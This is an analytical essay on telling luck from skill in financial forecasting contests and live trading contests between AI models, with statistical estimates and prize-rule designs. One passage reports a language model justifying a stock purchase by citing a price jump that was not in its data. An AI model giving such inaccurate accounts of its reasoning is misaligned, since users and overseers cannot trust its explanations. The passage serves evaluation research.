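The correlation between entrants' results in two seasons, across the whole field, would be a much better test. It should leave out rounds at the end of the first season that share market days with the second, and treat dropouts and missed rounds separately. With 820 independent entrants, the correlation would have a standard error of about 0.035. The real uncertainty would be larger, because entrants train on the same data and a year contains only about four separate 60-day periods.

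### What Numerai's fund says about its entrants

The hedge fund that trades on the combined model gained 20% in 2022, according to Benzinga, then lost 17% in 2023 and gained 25% in 2024, according to Hedgeweek (2025). These returns would have turned $100 into about $125. The average annual return was 9.5%, but its standard error is about 13 percentage points because there are only three years of returns and they vary widely.

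The record from 2024 onward looks much better. Numerai reports a Sharpe ratio of 2.75 for that year, with only one losing month. A fund with no skill would have about a 2% chance of reaching that ratio in at least one of its first six years. By August 2025 the fund had also gained in 15 consecutive months, according to its founder, Richard Craib. If each month were a fair coin flip, a run that long would occur in about one in 1,100 six-year periods, though a fund's odds are somewhat better because it earns interest on cash.

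The fund therefore probably had a real edge in this period. But market conditions may also have helped. Benzinga reports that the fund was up about 6% in 2025 by then, compared with 7% for an index of similar funds. The 2024 figures imply an annual volatility of about 9%, and at that level a loss like the one in 2023 would be very rare. Either the fund was riskier in 2023 or it changed afterward. Benzinga says that it began to cut losing positions faster and to focus on better contributors, so we can't tell from the recovery which change helped.

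Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close*, from December 2026, reports that Numerai's assets grew from about $540 million to more than $900 million in a year. Much of that growth may have come from new investments, so it does not show the fund's return in 2026.

Even a clearly skilled fund would say little about any one entrant. If N forecasts each have a correlation of r with returns and a correlation of c with one another, their average has a correlation with returns of

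r × √[N / (1 + (N − 1)c)]

If 1,000 forecasts each have a correlation of 0.01 with the outcome and 0.1 with one another, their average has a correlation of 0.031 with the outcome. The data needed to detect a correlation grows with the inverse square of its size, so the average needs about a tenth as much data as a single forecast. Skill that would take a decade to detect in one entrant could be detected in the combined model in a year. A fund can also be good even if many of its entrants have no skill, because their errors largely cancel out.

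Numerai's *NumerCon 2026* (2026) states that the combined model continues to outperform any single internal model. This supports the idea that combining helps, as it did in M6's forecasting track, but the comparison does not include the best entrants. The fund's returns also depend on how the company turns forecasts into trades and controls risk.

AI agents may reduce the benefit of combining forecasts. Numerai now lets them build models and submit predictions on their own, and Hedgeweek reports more than 100,000 sessions through this system. If many agents make similar choices and c rises to 0.3, the score of the 1,000 forecasts averaged together falls from 0.031 to 0.018.

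### Repeat winners on Kaggle

Some people win repeatedly on Kaggle. The site has reserved its Competitions Grandmaster title for people with at least five gold medals, including one won alone. But most Kaggle contests have nothing to do with finance, and many have far less noise than the financial ones, so the title is mainly evidence of general modeling ability. No count of repeat medalists in the financial contests appears to have been published, so it is unclear whether the same people win medals more often than they would by luck.

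A simple calculation gives a standard for such a count. Suppose the same 1,000 people enter ten large contests alone, and gold medals go to the top 0.5% of each field. The ten contests form 45 pairs. If scores in different contests are unrelated, the expected number of cases in which someone wins gold in both contests of a pair is

45 × 1,000 × 0.005² ≈ 1.1

If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the expected number is about 22. One or two repeat medalists would therefore be weak evidence of skill, but twenty would be strong evidence. People who enter more contests have more chances to repeat, so a real count would need to include everyone who entered, not only the winners. It would also need to count each team's result only once, because the members share it.

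Even if many winners won again, it would still be unclear what kind of skill had lasted. Good entrants test their models in time order, average several of them and update them as new data arrives, which helps in predicting both volatility and returns. Entrants who are good at finding leaks in the data would also win repeat medals, at least in contests without live evaluation.

Comparing different kinds of contest could help separate these abilities. If entrants' results in a financial contest predicted their later financial results much better than their results in image recognition, that would suggest a skill specific to markets. General modeling ability would be the simplest explanation if they predicted financial results no better. The comparison would have to involve similar levels of noise in both kinds of contest, or correct for the difference, because noisier results weaken correlations.

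## Live trading contests between AI models

A person can build a record over many seasons, but AI companies replace their models every few months, so a model may enter only one or two contests. Testing it on past prices would give it a longer record, but its training data may contain the outcomes.

### Why researchers test models on live markets

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested the recall of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna by asking it how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, and 75% had the right direction, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval that included zero. A real stock-market forecast with a correlation of only 0.1 would be very profitable,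 so even a little recall can look like extraordinary skill.

Careless timing can also leak future information into a test. Wang tested a rule that buys a stock for one day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by calendar date, but lost 0.07% when the test used each headline only after its publication, because 178 of the headlines had appeared after the market closed.

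Live evaluation prevents both errors, but nobody can repeat a live contest. A model released next year can't trade live on the days that produced this year's ranking.

### Alpha Arena, Season 1

The best-known live contest between models is Alpha Arena, which the American research company Nof1 started in October 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the rules. Six models each traded $10,000 of real money on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. Every two to three minutes, each model received prices, trading volumes and technical indicators for six cryptocurrencies, but no news. It could bet on rising or falling prices and use leverage to hold positions larger than its capital.

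The season lasted 17 days. The final returns below come from Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), and Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* reports matching dollar amounts.

| Model | Return | Trades, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | 43 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | 38 |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | 238 |
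| GPT-5 | −62.7% | – |

The order seems to have held fairly well during the season, but the final returns include earlier gains and losses. At one point, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, DeepSeek led with a gain of 46%, followed by Qwen and Claude, while GPT-5 had lost 75%. From then to the end, DeepSeek's account fell by about 28% and GPT-5's rose by about 49%.

In one of Nof1's examples, Claude held positions worth about $91,000 on the third day with an account of $12,296, so a 1% fall in all its coins would have reduced the account by 7.4%. Its total gain had risen from 3% to 23% in less than 16 hours, mostly because of one bet on Bitcoin, but it finished the season with a loss of 31%.

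### Could luck explain the gaps in Season 1?

Nof1 acknowledges that one short season has little statistical power. A rough calculation shows how little. Suppose each coin's daily return has a standard deviation of 4%, and each pair of coins has a correlation of 0.8. Over 17 days, one coin's return then has a standard deviation of 4% × √17, or 16.5%. Spreading the money equally over six coins reduces this only to

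4% × √17 × √(0.8 + 0.2/6) ≈ 15%

Leverage multiplies that figure. The table assumes that the six models have no skill and that their results are independent and normally distributed. Every column after the first is in percentage points.

| Positions as a multiple of capital | Standard deviation of one return | 95% margin on one return | Average gap between best and worst | Gap needed for significance at 5% |
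|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | ±30 | 38 | 61 |
| 2 | 30 | ±59 | 76 | 121 |
| 3 | 45 | ±89 | 114 | 182 |

The gap between Qwen's and GPT-5's returns was 85 percentage points, about what luck would produce if the models held positions worth 2.2 times their capital. If the positions were worth twice their capital, the 95% interval around Qwen's return would run from −37% to +81%. The gap would be statistically significant only if the positions were worth less than about 1.4 times their capital. The gaps between all other pairs of models were smaller.

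Nof1 does not report average leverage, but 1.4 is probably too low. Even an account that holds no positions for nine-tenths of the season and ten times its capital for the rest is as exposed to luck as one that always holds 3.2 times its capital. The normal distribution fits poorly at high leverage because an account can lose only about 100% of its capital. If the models made similar bets, chance would produce smaller gaps between them, but with a correlation of 0.4 between their results, the gap needed to distinguish two models at a leverage of 2 would still be 94 points. It is therefore doubtful that the season's returns alone distinguish any two models.

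Trading costs are a more dependable difference between the models. Nof1 found that fees dominated the results in its early trial runs because models traded too often for tiny gains. If a typical position in Season 1 was worth as much as the starting capital, and buying and selling each cost 0.05%, Gemini's 238 trades would have cost about 24% of that capital and Claude's 38 trades about 4%. A model that always trades as often as Gemini did will keep losing money to fees, which makes it less skilled in the sense used here.

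### Season 1.5 and other live contests

Nof1 ran Season 1.5 from November 20 to December 3, 2025, with eight models. This time they traded contracts that track six American technology stocks and the Nasdaq-100 index. Each model traded four $10,000 accounts under different conditions. One was a baseline, one required strict limits on losses, one allowed more leverage, and one let the model see its rivals' balances and ranks.

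Only 6 of the 32 accounts made money, according to Sina, and together the accounts lost about a third of their value. The winner was xAI's Grok 4.20, which gained 12.1% across its four accounts and 34.6% in the best one. Aigazine, a website, reports gains of between 0.5% and 3.7% for Grok's other three accounts. The four account figures average 10.2%, not 12.1%, so the figures may come from different days.

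All four of Grok 4.20's accounts made a profit. If six of the 32 accounts were profitable at random, all four accounts of any one model would be profitable in only about one contest in 300. But the four accounts traded the same stocks in the same two weeks, so a single good or lucky view of the market could have made all of them profitable.

The ranking from Season 1 changed in Season 1.5. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1 had been the only profitable models in Season 1, but shortly after Season 1.5 each was down about 40%, according to figures from Aigazine. GPT-5.1, the successor to the model that had finished last, was down 11%. The assets and conditions also changed between seasons, so the comparison does not show whether either result was luck.

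Sina reports that Season 2 had not begun by late November 2026. Nof1 plans to make the season longer and to add simple benchmarks such as buying and holding. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told ThinkAdvisor (2026) that just giving a language model money to trade is "not a thing yet".

The blog Flat Circle tracks 11 live trading contests between AI models, and Sina reports that the median model made money in only two of them. If the median model were equally likely to make or lose money in each contest, it would make money in two or fewer about 3% of the time. That calculation assumes the contests are independent, but they share models and market conditions. Fees also lower every result, so the count is better evidence that frequent trading is expensive than that the models choose assets badly.

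### Chinese stocks without names or dates

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tried to make a long backtest fair by hiding anything a model might recognize. The researchers, mostly from Tsinghua University and the AI company Stepfun, tested ten models on the stocks in China's CSI 300 index. The models saw labels such as "asset_0006" instead of company names, and day numbers instead of dates. They could study past prices and trading volumes, but received no news and could not bet against stocks. The backtest covered 548 trading days, from January 2024 to April 2026.

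When Zhu and colleagues gave one of Stepfun's models only a list of company names, without any prices, it still traded, but it held only cash when they replaced the names with labels. With names and prices visible, the same model justified one purchase by citing a jump in the share price of the chipmaker SMIC on a specific date, though its data did not include that jump.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether models could identify the disguised stocks and dates. The best attempts identified 3.0% of the stocks on the first guess, ten times the 0.3% expected from random guessing, though the researchers consider this negligible. Dates were easier to guess, and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 came within seven trading days 16% of the time, compared with 1.9% at random. Knowing the date could help in a period when the index once rose 24% in about two months, but GLM-5.1 finished second from last, so any recall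 evidently helped it little.

The table shows each model's median return over several runs. Turnover is the value traded per year as a multiple of the portfolio. The last column shows the average return across runs after subtracting the effects of the market and nine investment styles, such as a preference for volatile stocks.

| Model | Return | Sharpe ratio | Turnover | Stock selection, percentage points |
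|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | 1.13 | 32 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | 0.98 | 14 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | 1.15 | 14 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | 0.98 | 32 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | 0.89 | 44 | −7.4 |
| CSI 300 index | +36.9% | – | 0 | – |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | 0.49 | 25 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | 0.29 | 101 | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | 0.19 | 73 | −43.0 |
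| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | 0.10 | 100 | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | −0.34 | 85 | −77.8 |

Zhu and colleagues do not report how much the runs behind this ranking varied or test whether any two models differ. As a rough check, a Sharpe ratio measured over the 548-day backtest has a standard error of about 0.68, and so does a model's average lead over the index divided by the standard deviation of that lead. This second ratio was 0.48 for Qwen and −0.77 for Kimi, so neither differed significantly from the index, even before any correction for choosing the best and worst of ten.

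The Sharpe ratios of Qwen and Kimi differ by 1.47. If the returns of every pair of models had a correlation of 0.7, the gap between the best and worst of ten models would have to be 1.66 to be significant. If the correlation were 0.8, a gap of 1.36 would be enough. Qwen may therefore have been better than Kimi, but the differences among the top five models are far too small to rank them.

The evidence of bad trading is stronger. The four models with the highest turnover also had the four worst results for stock selection, which would happen by chance only once in 210 times. At the study's trading costs, their turnover would have cost 16 to 22 percentage points over the whole period, which explains some of their losses but not most of them. They may also have overpaid by buying stocks just after sharp rises, since the language models as a group strongly favored stocks that had recently risen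 during the trading day.

Another contest produced a different ranking. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a live currency contest that began in April 2026 with ten models and $100,000 for each. After six weeks, according to the school's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, Qwen, Kimi and Seed had the highest returns, while DeepSeek, MiniMax and Claude had lost substantial amounts. Across the eight model families that Zhu and colleagues also tested, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.4. Eight is too few to show whether models that do well in one contest also tend to do well in another.

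### FINCHAL and the limit of luck

*Writing Down the Line Between Luck and Skill*, by VIDRAFT_LAB, describes FINCHAL, a contest open to people and AI agents that runs for 122 days, until December 24, 2026. Entrants choose a separate position in each of Nvidia shares, Bitcoin, gold and crude oil, between −1 (a full bet on a falling price) and +1 (a full bet on a rising price). As part of the scoring, the organizers simulate 20,000 zero-skill traders per asset, charge them trading costs, and call the 95th percentile of their results the "luck ceiling".

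By definition, a zero-skill entrant who trades like the simulated ones has a 5% chance of beating that ceiling. Among 100 such entrants, about five would beat it on each asset, and if their results were independent, at least one would do so in 99.4% of contests. To lower that 99.4% to 5%, the organizers would have to set the ceiling at the 99.95th percentile, which is roughly the tenth-best result among the 20,000.

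FINCHAL ranks entrants by how unlikely their results would be for simulated traders with no skill. The ranking does not correct for the number of entrants. The best of 100 unskilled entrants would on average have a result that only 1% of the simulated traders match. If everyone trades the same asset over the same period, the ranking is also identical to a ranking by return. The organizers had planned to rank entrants across assets too, but dropped this because extreme returns are much more common in some assets than in others. They now award a separate $500 prize for each asset.

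The ceiling also depends on how the simulated traders behave. If each picks a new random position between −1 and +1 every day, their gains and losses partly cancel out, and their results have a standard deviation only 1/√3 (58%) as large as that of a trader who holds a full position throughout. An entrant who chose +1 or −1 with a single coin toss and held that position throughout would beat the ceiling 17% of the time.

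If 100 entrants did this, their results would all depend on the same price move. In about one contest in three, the price would move far enough for the roughly 50 entrants who had guessed the right direction to pass. In the other contests, nobody would pass. Trading costs would make the ceiling even easier to beat, because the simulated traders would pay them every day and the entrants only once.

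Comparing each entrant with random versions of its own trades avoids much of this problem. Wang took 91 backtests of six models and made 1,000 random versions of each, keeping the date and direction of every trade but replacing the stock with a random one from the same sector. Seven of the 91 runs scored above the 95th percentile of their own random versions, and six scored below the 5th. Four or five would be expected at each end by luck alone, so there was little sign of skill in choosing stocks. The method tests only the choice of stock, not the timing of trades.

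### The same model can trade differently each time

Contests between AI models have a source of luck that other contests lack, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same model may buy a stock in one run and ignore it in another. The next prompts then describe different portfolios, so the two runs can diverge further. Small changes to the instructions can also have large effects. Nof1 found that several models misread prices listed from newest to oldest, even when the prompt explained the order.

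Wang's backtests each covered about a year. When two runs of the same model differed only in their random seed, their returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points between runs. In 2026, the average returns of the best and worst of the six models were 8.7 points apart. Three of those averages came from a single run each, and run-to-run variation alone could produce a gap about that large.

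Runs of the same model may have differed much more in Zhu and colleagues' data. GPT-5.5's daily returns added up to 36.9% on average across its runs, but they would add up to about 55% in a run with its median return and median Sharpe ratio. For the other nine models, the two figures are within about 7 points of each other. If GPT-5.5 had three runs, the total for at least one must have been more than 50 points below the median.

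Running several copies of a model in parallel reduces this noise. If *m* is the standard deviation of the luck that all copies share and *v* that of the luck specific to each run, the average of *n* runs has a standard error of

√(m² + v²/n)

In Wang's study, the standard error of a run's annual alpha was typically 7.2 points. If luck specific to each run accounts for 4.6 points, luck shared by all runs accounts for 5.5, because variances add. Averaging four runs then lowers the standard error to 6.0, and averaging 100 lowers it only to 5.6. Averaging doesn't remove the shared luck because all copies of the model trade in the same market. If the model tends to favor technology stocks, a good year for technology will help every copy.

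Parallel runs would still show whether a habit such as frequent trading is typical of the model or appeared by chance in one run, and would let the host measure *v* directly. The host would have to report the average, because luck inflates the best result of several runs. For example, Grok 4.20's 34.6% gain in Season 1.5 was the best of four accounts that together gained 12.1%.

Lengthening a contest reduces the standard error more than adding parallel runs does, as the earlier calculations of contest length suggest. By the same method, one run over four years would have a standard error of 3.6 points, well below what even 100 parallel runs could achieve in one year.

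## Prize rules that reward risk and prize rules that reward accuracy

Entrants can partly control how much luck affects their results, by taking larger or smaller positions and by copying their rivals or betting against them. If a host pays only the top few ranks, finishing 20th earns no more than finishing last, so an entrant may gain from taking more risk even when it lowers the expected score.

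### How an honest forecast can lose

Suppose ten entrants forecast whether the market will rise in each of five months. They all know that the true probability is 0.6 every month and that the months are independent. The best average Brier score wins, and a random draw settles ties. Nine entrants forecast 0.6 throughout. The tenth has these options:

| Forecast every month | Expected Brier score | Beats the other nine if the market rises in | Chance of first place |
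|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0–2 months | 32% |
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.24 | never; always ties | 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 4–5 months | 34% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 4–5 months | 34% |

The honest forecast has the best expected score but the lowest chance of winning. A forecast of 0.9 is expected to score much worse than the benchmark of 0.5, but it more than triples the entrant's chance of winning. A forecast of 0.5 raises that chance nearly as much without exaggerating, because it also differs from the other nine forecasts.

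Misstating a forecast gains an entrant less when rivals' forecasts already vary. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a five-question contest between 30 ordinary entrants and one who knew the true distribution of every answer. That entrant finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, and 17.3% of the time when misstating their uncertainty on two of the questions. The second figure is the best result from many distortions they tried, so luck has probably inflated it a little. After about ten questions, an entrant had much less to gain from distorting any one of them.

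Even with many questions, however, an entrant can sometimes improve its chance of winning by reporting probabilities it does not believe. Suppose the true probability of each event is either 0.6 or 0.4. One entrant knows which, and its only rival always answers 0.5. Over 100 questions, the informed entrant wins about 85% of the time if it is honest. If it moves every forecast halfway toward 0.5, its expected score gets slightly worse, but it wins about 94% of the time because the rival is less likely to get ahead by luck. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* proves that this kind of hedging can improve an entrant's chance of winning however many questions there are. It also proves that two entrants will stay roughly honest if both have a chance of winning and neither knows much about how good the other is.

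*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 college basketball contest, on his strategy. Landgraf modeled his rivals' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. When entrants do this, the host receives forecasts designed to win, which may not be the entrants' best estimates.

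In a contest ranked by total return, the easiest way to improve the odds of a lucky win is to take larger positions. If 100 unskilled entrants have independent, normally distributed returns of equal volatility, each has a 1% chance of winning. If one of them doubles their positions, their chance of winning rises to about 11%, and so does their chance of finishing last.

### Staněk's rank-seeking portfolio

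Taking larger positions hardly changes an entrant's information ratio (IR) in M6, but an entrant can still choose how closely its results follow everyone else's. Suppose 162 entrants hold the market and one bets against it. The entrant betting against the market finishes first when the market falls, about one year in three, and last otherwise. It is far more likely to win than any rival, even though it expects to lose money.

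Staněk developed this idea into a full strategy for his simulated version of M6. Before each round, the entrant chooses how many of the 100 assets to buy and how many to bet against, then picks the assets at random. The choice depends on the number of rounds left and the gap between the entrant's IR and the leading rival's. Staněk first found the best choice for every possible gap in the last round, then used those answers to solve the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

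The strategy starts by betting against most assets, because its rivals mostly buy. Once it is level or ahead, it mostly buys too, so that luck that helps its rivals also helps it. If it falls far behind, or is behind with little time left, it goes back to betting against more assets.

Staněk tested it in his model and also in contests built by resampling M6's actual returns and portfolios.

| | Expected IR | Share of positions bought | Chance of first place | Chance of top 5 | Chance of top 20 |
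|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: random entrant | 2.96 | 54% | 0.006 | 0.031 | 0.123 |
| Model: rank-seeking entrant | −6.78 | 29% | 0.019 | 0.063 | 0.126 |
| Resampled M6: typical entrant | −2.51 | 74% | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.122 |
| Resampled M6: rank-seeking entrant | −1.44 | 31% | 0.059 | 0.166 | 0.287 |

In the model, the strategy involves no skill at picking assets and has a strongly negative expected IR, yet it triples the chance of first place. It wins slightly more often than the skilled entrant in Staněk's earlier simulation whose expected IR was almost double the market's. It also makes finishing at or near the bottom much more likely.

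The resampled result is even better but probably overstates what the strategy would achieve in other years. Returns during M6 were below their long-run average, so betting against assets cost little. The rank-seeking entrant even had a better expected IR than the typical entrant, although Staněk writes that it was worse in both tests. If the resampling also gave each rival a different entrant's portfolio every round, no rival would have bet against the market all year, making the field easier to beat.

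In *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios*, Staněk (2024) explains that he used a simpler version of the idea in M6. He bought all 100 assets in the first four rounds and bet against ten of them in each of the next three. As his ranking worsened, he bet against all 100 in the eighth round, and most of them happened to fall. He then bought everything again for the last four rounds to protect his position, and finished sixth. He estimates that this approach raised his chance of a top-20 place from 0.12 to at most 0.19, and he attributes his sixth place mostly to chance.

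### Did other M6 entrants play for rank?

M6 paid the top five entrants over the whole year and the top three in each quarter. Staněk found that 24 of the 25 top-five places across the four quarters and the full year went to entrants whose share of purchases was below the median for that period. A falling market does not fully explain this, because entrants below the median still took four of the five places in the last quarter, when the benchmark did well (IR of 4.72).

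Rank-seeking would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that anyone was seeking rank. Entrants who made many bets against assets were also overrepresented at the bottom of the ranking. Any portfolio that differs from the crowd's tends to finish near the top or bottom, whatever the reason for holding it. Some entrants may have expected prices to fall in 2022, and others may have balanced purchases with bets against assets to reduce their market risk, as many hedge funds do. The 25 places are also not independent, because the annual ranking covers the same months as the quarterly ones.

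The average share of purchases is a poor measure of intent, as Staněk's entry shows. He is the one entrant known to have played for rank. But about 89% of his positions over the year were purchases, compared with a median of 80%, so by this measure he would count as a conventional buyer.

Timing would better distinguish rank-seekers from entrants who were pessimistic about the market. Rank-seekers should bet against more assets after falling behind and copy the field after taking the lead, while pessimists should not react to their rank. The M6 records contain every portfolio and every ranking, so researchers could test this. Staněk cites a 1996 study of fund managers by Brown and colleagues, which found that those who were behind at midyear tended to choose more volatile portfolios for the rest of the year than those who were ahead.

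### A lottery that makes honesty the best way to win

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly the best policy if it picks the winner without randomness. They therefore designed a lottery, called ELF, that gives accurate entrants better odds. For a single yes-or-no question with n entrants, it works like this:

1. Give each forecast a score R between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score.
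2. Give every entrant an equal chance, 1/n.
3. Raise or lower that chance according to how the entrant's score compares with the average of the others.
4. Draw the winner at random using these chances.

The chance of winning for entrant i is

1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average R of the other entrants)

The adjustments cancel out across the field, so the chances always add up to 1. An entrant's own forecast affects only Rᵢ, and because the Brier score is proper, an honest forecast gives the best expected Rᵢ.

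In an example from *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, an event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice honestly forecasts 0.5, while Bob forecasts 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. If the best score wins, Alice can't win with her honest forecast, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't. Forecasting 1 would raise her chance from zero to 50%. Under ELF, her honest forecast gives her a 38.7% chance, while Bob and Charlie average 30.7%. Forecasting 1 would lower her chance to 30.3%.

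With several questions, ELF averages each entrant's chance of winning across them. Entrants still do best by reporting what they believe, even if the questions are closely related, and more accurate entrants always have better odds. But no entrant's chance can exceed 2/n, where n is the number of entrants. In a field of 163, even a perfect forecaster competing against the worst possible rivals would win only 1.2% of the time.

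A second version, I-ELF, is better at finding the most accurate entrant. It holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the most accurate entrant's chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of questions grows. If entrants also believe the questions are independent, they have the best chance of winning when they report their true beliefs.

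Financial contests seldom meet these conditions, because assets share much of their movement. This can also restore the incentive to distort forecasts. An entrant whose forecasts mostly bet on a rising market has a real chance of winning only if the market rises. The entrant may then do better to answer the remaining questions as if a rise were certain, because those answers will hardly matter if the market doesn't rise.

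Both versions also need scores with fixed limits, which rules out portfolio returns and Sharpe ratios.

### How many questions a fair contest needs

*Efficient Competitions* calculates how many independent yes-or-no questions are enough to choose a good entrant reliably. It also proposes a different lottery, Multiplicative Weights, in which an entrant's chance of winning is proportional to

exp(η × total score)

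where η is a small number that the host chooses. A small η makes the outcome more random but keeps entrants closer to honesty. Frongillo and colleagues extended the result to related questions.

The table applies the published formulas to a contest with 100 entrants. The goal is a 95% chance of choosing one whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best. The formulas cover the worst case, so a typical contest would need fewer questions.

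| Rule | Questions that are enough |
|---|---|
| Best score wins, if everyone is honest | 1,500 |
| I-ELF, original calculation | 18 million |
| I-ELF, improved calculation | 440,000 |
| Multiplicative Weights | 166,000 |
| Multiplicative Weights, each question closely related to up to ten | 39 million |

Multiplicative Weights has a much bigger advantage over I-ELF when there are more entrants. With 10,000 entrants, it needs about 260,000 questions, while I-ELF needs 68 million. Related questions increase the number required, which grows with the square of how many move together. Frongillo and colleagues' result also assumes that questions outside each group have almost no influence on those inside it, which is unlikely for stocks that all respond to the same market.

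Even these numbers are too low for market forecasts, because a margin of 0.1 is far too large. In the earlier example of monthly stock returns, knowing the true probabilities improved the Brier score by only 0.0016 over the benchmark, so the benchmark itself would count as a good choice. With a margin of 0.0016, the simple rule that the best score wins would need about six million questions, even if everyone were honest.

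The same problem arises if we apply Multiplicative Weights to M6's forecasting track. The best entrant beat the benchmark by 0.0035 per forecast over 1,200 forecasts, a total of 4.2. With the η used in the table (0.0025), that lead would have made the best entrant only 1% more likely to win than an entrant who submitted the benchmark.

Srinivasan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, no significant contest had used either lottery, partly because hosts do not want to choose winners at random. They also show that entrants gain from dishonesty because outcomes are noisy. If a host could score forecasts against the underlying truth, then under fairly broad conditions no entrant could gain by being dishonest while the others were honest. Reducing luck should therefore also reduce the reward for gambling.

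### Longer contests and more scoring periods

A longer live evaluation is the most direct way to reduce the effect of luck. In the contest where one entrant bets against a market that everyone else holds, that entrant's chance of winning falls from about one in three after one year to one in ten after ten years. But few hosts or entrants will wait that long, and the models may be out of date by the end.

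Dividing a contest into many scoring periods makes more work for entrants, and few M6 entrants made a new submission for every round. But having more periods lets the host see whether the same entrants keep doing well. Paying a prize for each period is still a mistake, because each prize then depends on a shorter and noisier record. M6's quarterly prizes therefore rewarded luck more than its annual prizes did.

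Entrants can also use frequent rankings to decide when to gamble. Staněk notes that after a single round, entrants could have learned from M6's public leaderboard that most of their rivals were buying. A host could stop entrants from reacting to their rank by keeping the scores secret until the end. That would make the contest less exciting, and anyone could still bet against the crowd from the start.

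Makridakis and colleagues suggest combining different contests into an "athlon", which would test a wider range of abilities. M6 did this on a small scale, with a prize for the best average rank across its two tracks. Staněk won it by finishing fourth in forecasting and sixth in investment, so luck in one track can still determine who wins a combined prize.

### Locked submissions and one entry per team

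Locking submissions before live evaluation, as G-Research did, also prevents entrants from changing their risk in response to their rank. But a locked model can't adapt to new conditions, and daily updates made a large difference to one leading entry in Jane Street's contest. Hosts can keep most of the benefit of updating by locking only the program and letting it refit the model on new data, though they then have to pay to run everyone's code.

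Limiting each team to one entry matters because extra entries are extra chances to be lucky. In the five-month example, an entrant with two accounts could forecast 0.5 with one and 0.7 with the other, and would win 65% of the time. Sempere and Lawsen point out that when scores depend on the field's average, a person could also make their real account look better by submitting bad forecasts from fake ones. ELF is open to the same abuse, and each fake account would also have its own chance of winning the prize. A host therefore has to check identities, which takes effort and may discourage some entrants.

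### Prizes proportional to score

If every entrant's payment rises in proportion to a proper score, honest forecasts earn the most on average and finishing first earns no bonus. Witkowski and colleagues note that hosts still prefer one large prize because it attracts more attention and is simpler to pay.

Proportional prizes would also be nearly equal in a financial contest. If M6 had divided $100,000 among its 163 entrants in proportion to how far each one's ranked probability score was below the worst possible value of 0.8, the average payment would have been about $613. The best forecaster would have received about $3 more than an entrant who submitted the benchmark.

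A host could widen the differences by paying only for the lead over the benchmark, but this rewards risk again unless entrants also pay when they fall short. If an unskilled entrant's lead averages zero with a standard deviation of s, paying only for positive leads gives that entrant an average prize of 0.4s, so doubling s doubles the expected prize. Numerai's staking avoids this, but entrants must be willing to risk their own money.

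Another option is to draw a single winner at random, with each entrant's chance proportional to their final account value. Under this rule, Qwen would have had a 28% chance of winning Alpha Arena's first season, and GPT-5 a 9% chance. Witkowski and colleagues explain that this rewards entrants for maximizing their expected balance in a play-money market, where the total money is fixed. In a real market the total changes, and each dollar adds more to an entrant's chance of winning when rivals have lost money. Entrants would therefore still have some reason to differ from the crowd, though much less than when only first place wins a prize.

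### Published uncertainty and shared prizes

Publishing the uncertainty in scores and ranks takes little extra work, since the host already has the data. FINCHAL's luck ceiling is one attempt to do this, though it needs a correction for the number of entrants. The main disadvantage for a host is that the results may show that the leading entrants are indistinguishable. Makridakis and colleagues recommend stating hypotheses before a contest begins, as psychologists do when they register a study in advance. A host who also chose the statistical test beforehand could not pick the one that made the winner look best.

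If a one-year portfolio contest shared the prize among all entrants whose scores did not differ significantly from the winner's, nearly everyone could get a share. The rule would also favor unusual portfolios, because the gap between two scores is noisier when the portfolios' returns are less correlated. Suppose two entrants both finish the year with Sharpe ratios 1 below the winner's. If one entrant's returns have a correlation of 0.9 with the winner's, the difference has a standard error of about 0.45, so a simple test would find that entrant significantly worse. If the other's returns are uncorrelated with the winner's, the standard error is about 1.4, so that entrant would count as tied and share the prize.

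Splitting the prize among everyone within a fixed margin of the winning ratio, such as 0.5, would treat both entrants alike. It would pay less for a narrow, lucky win, though it would not identify the most skilled entrant. It would also make extra accounts more valuable, because each one within the margin would collect a share.

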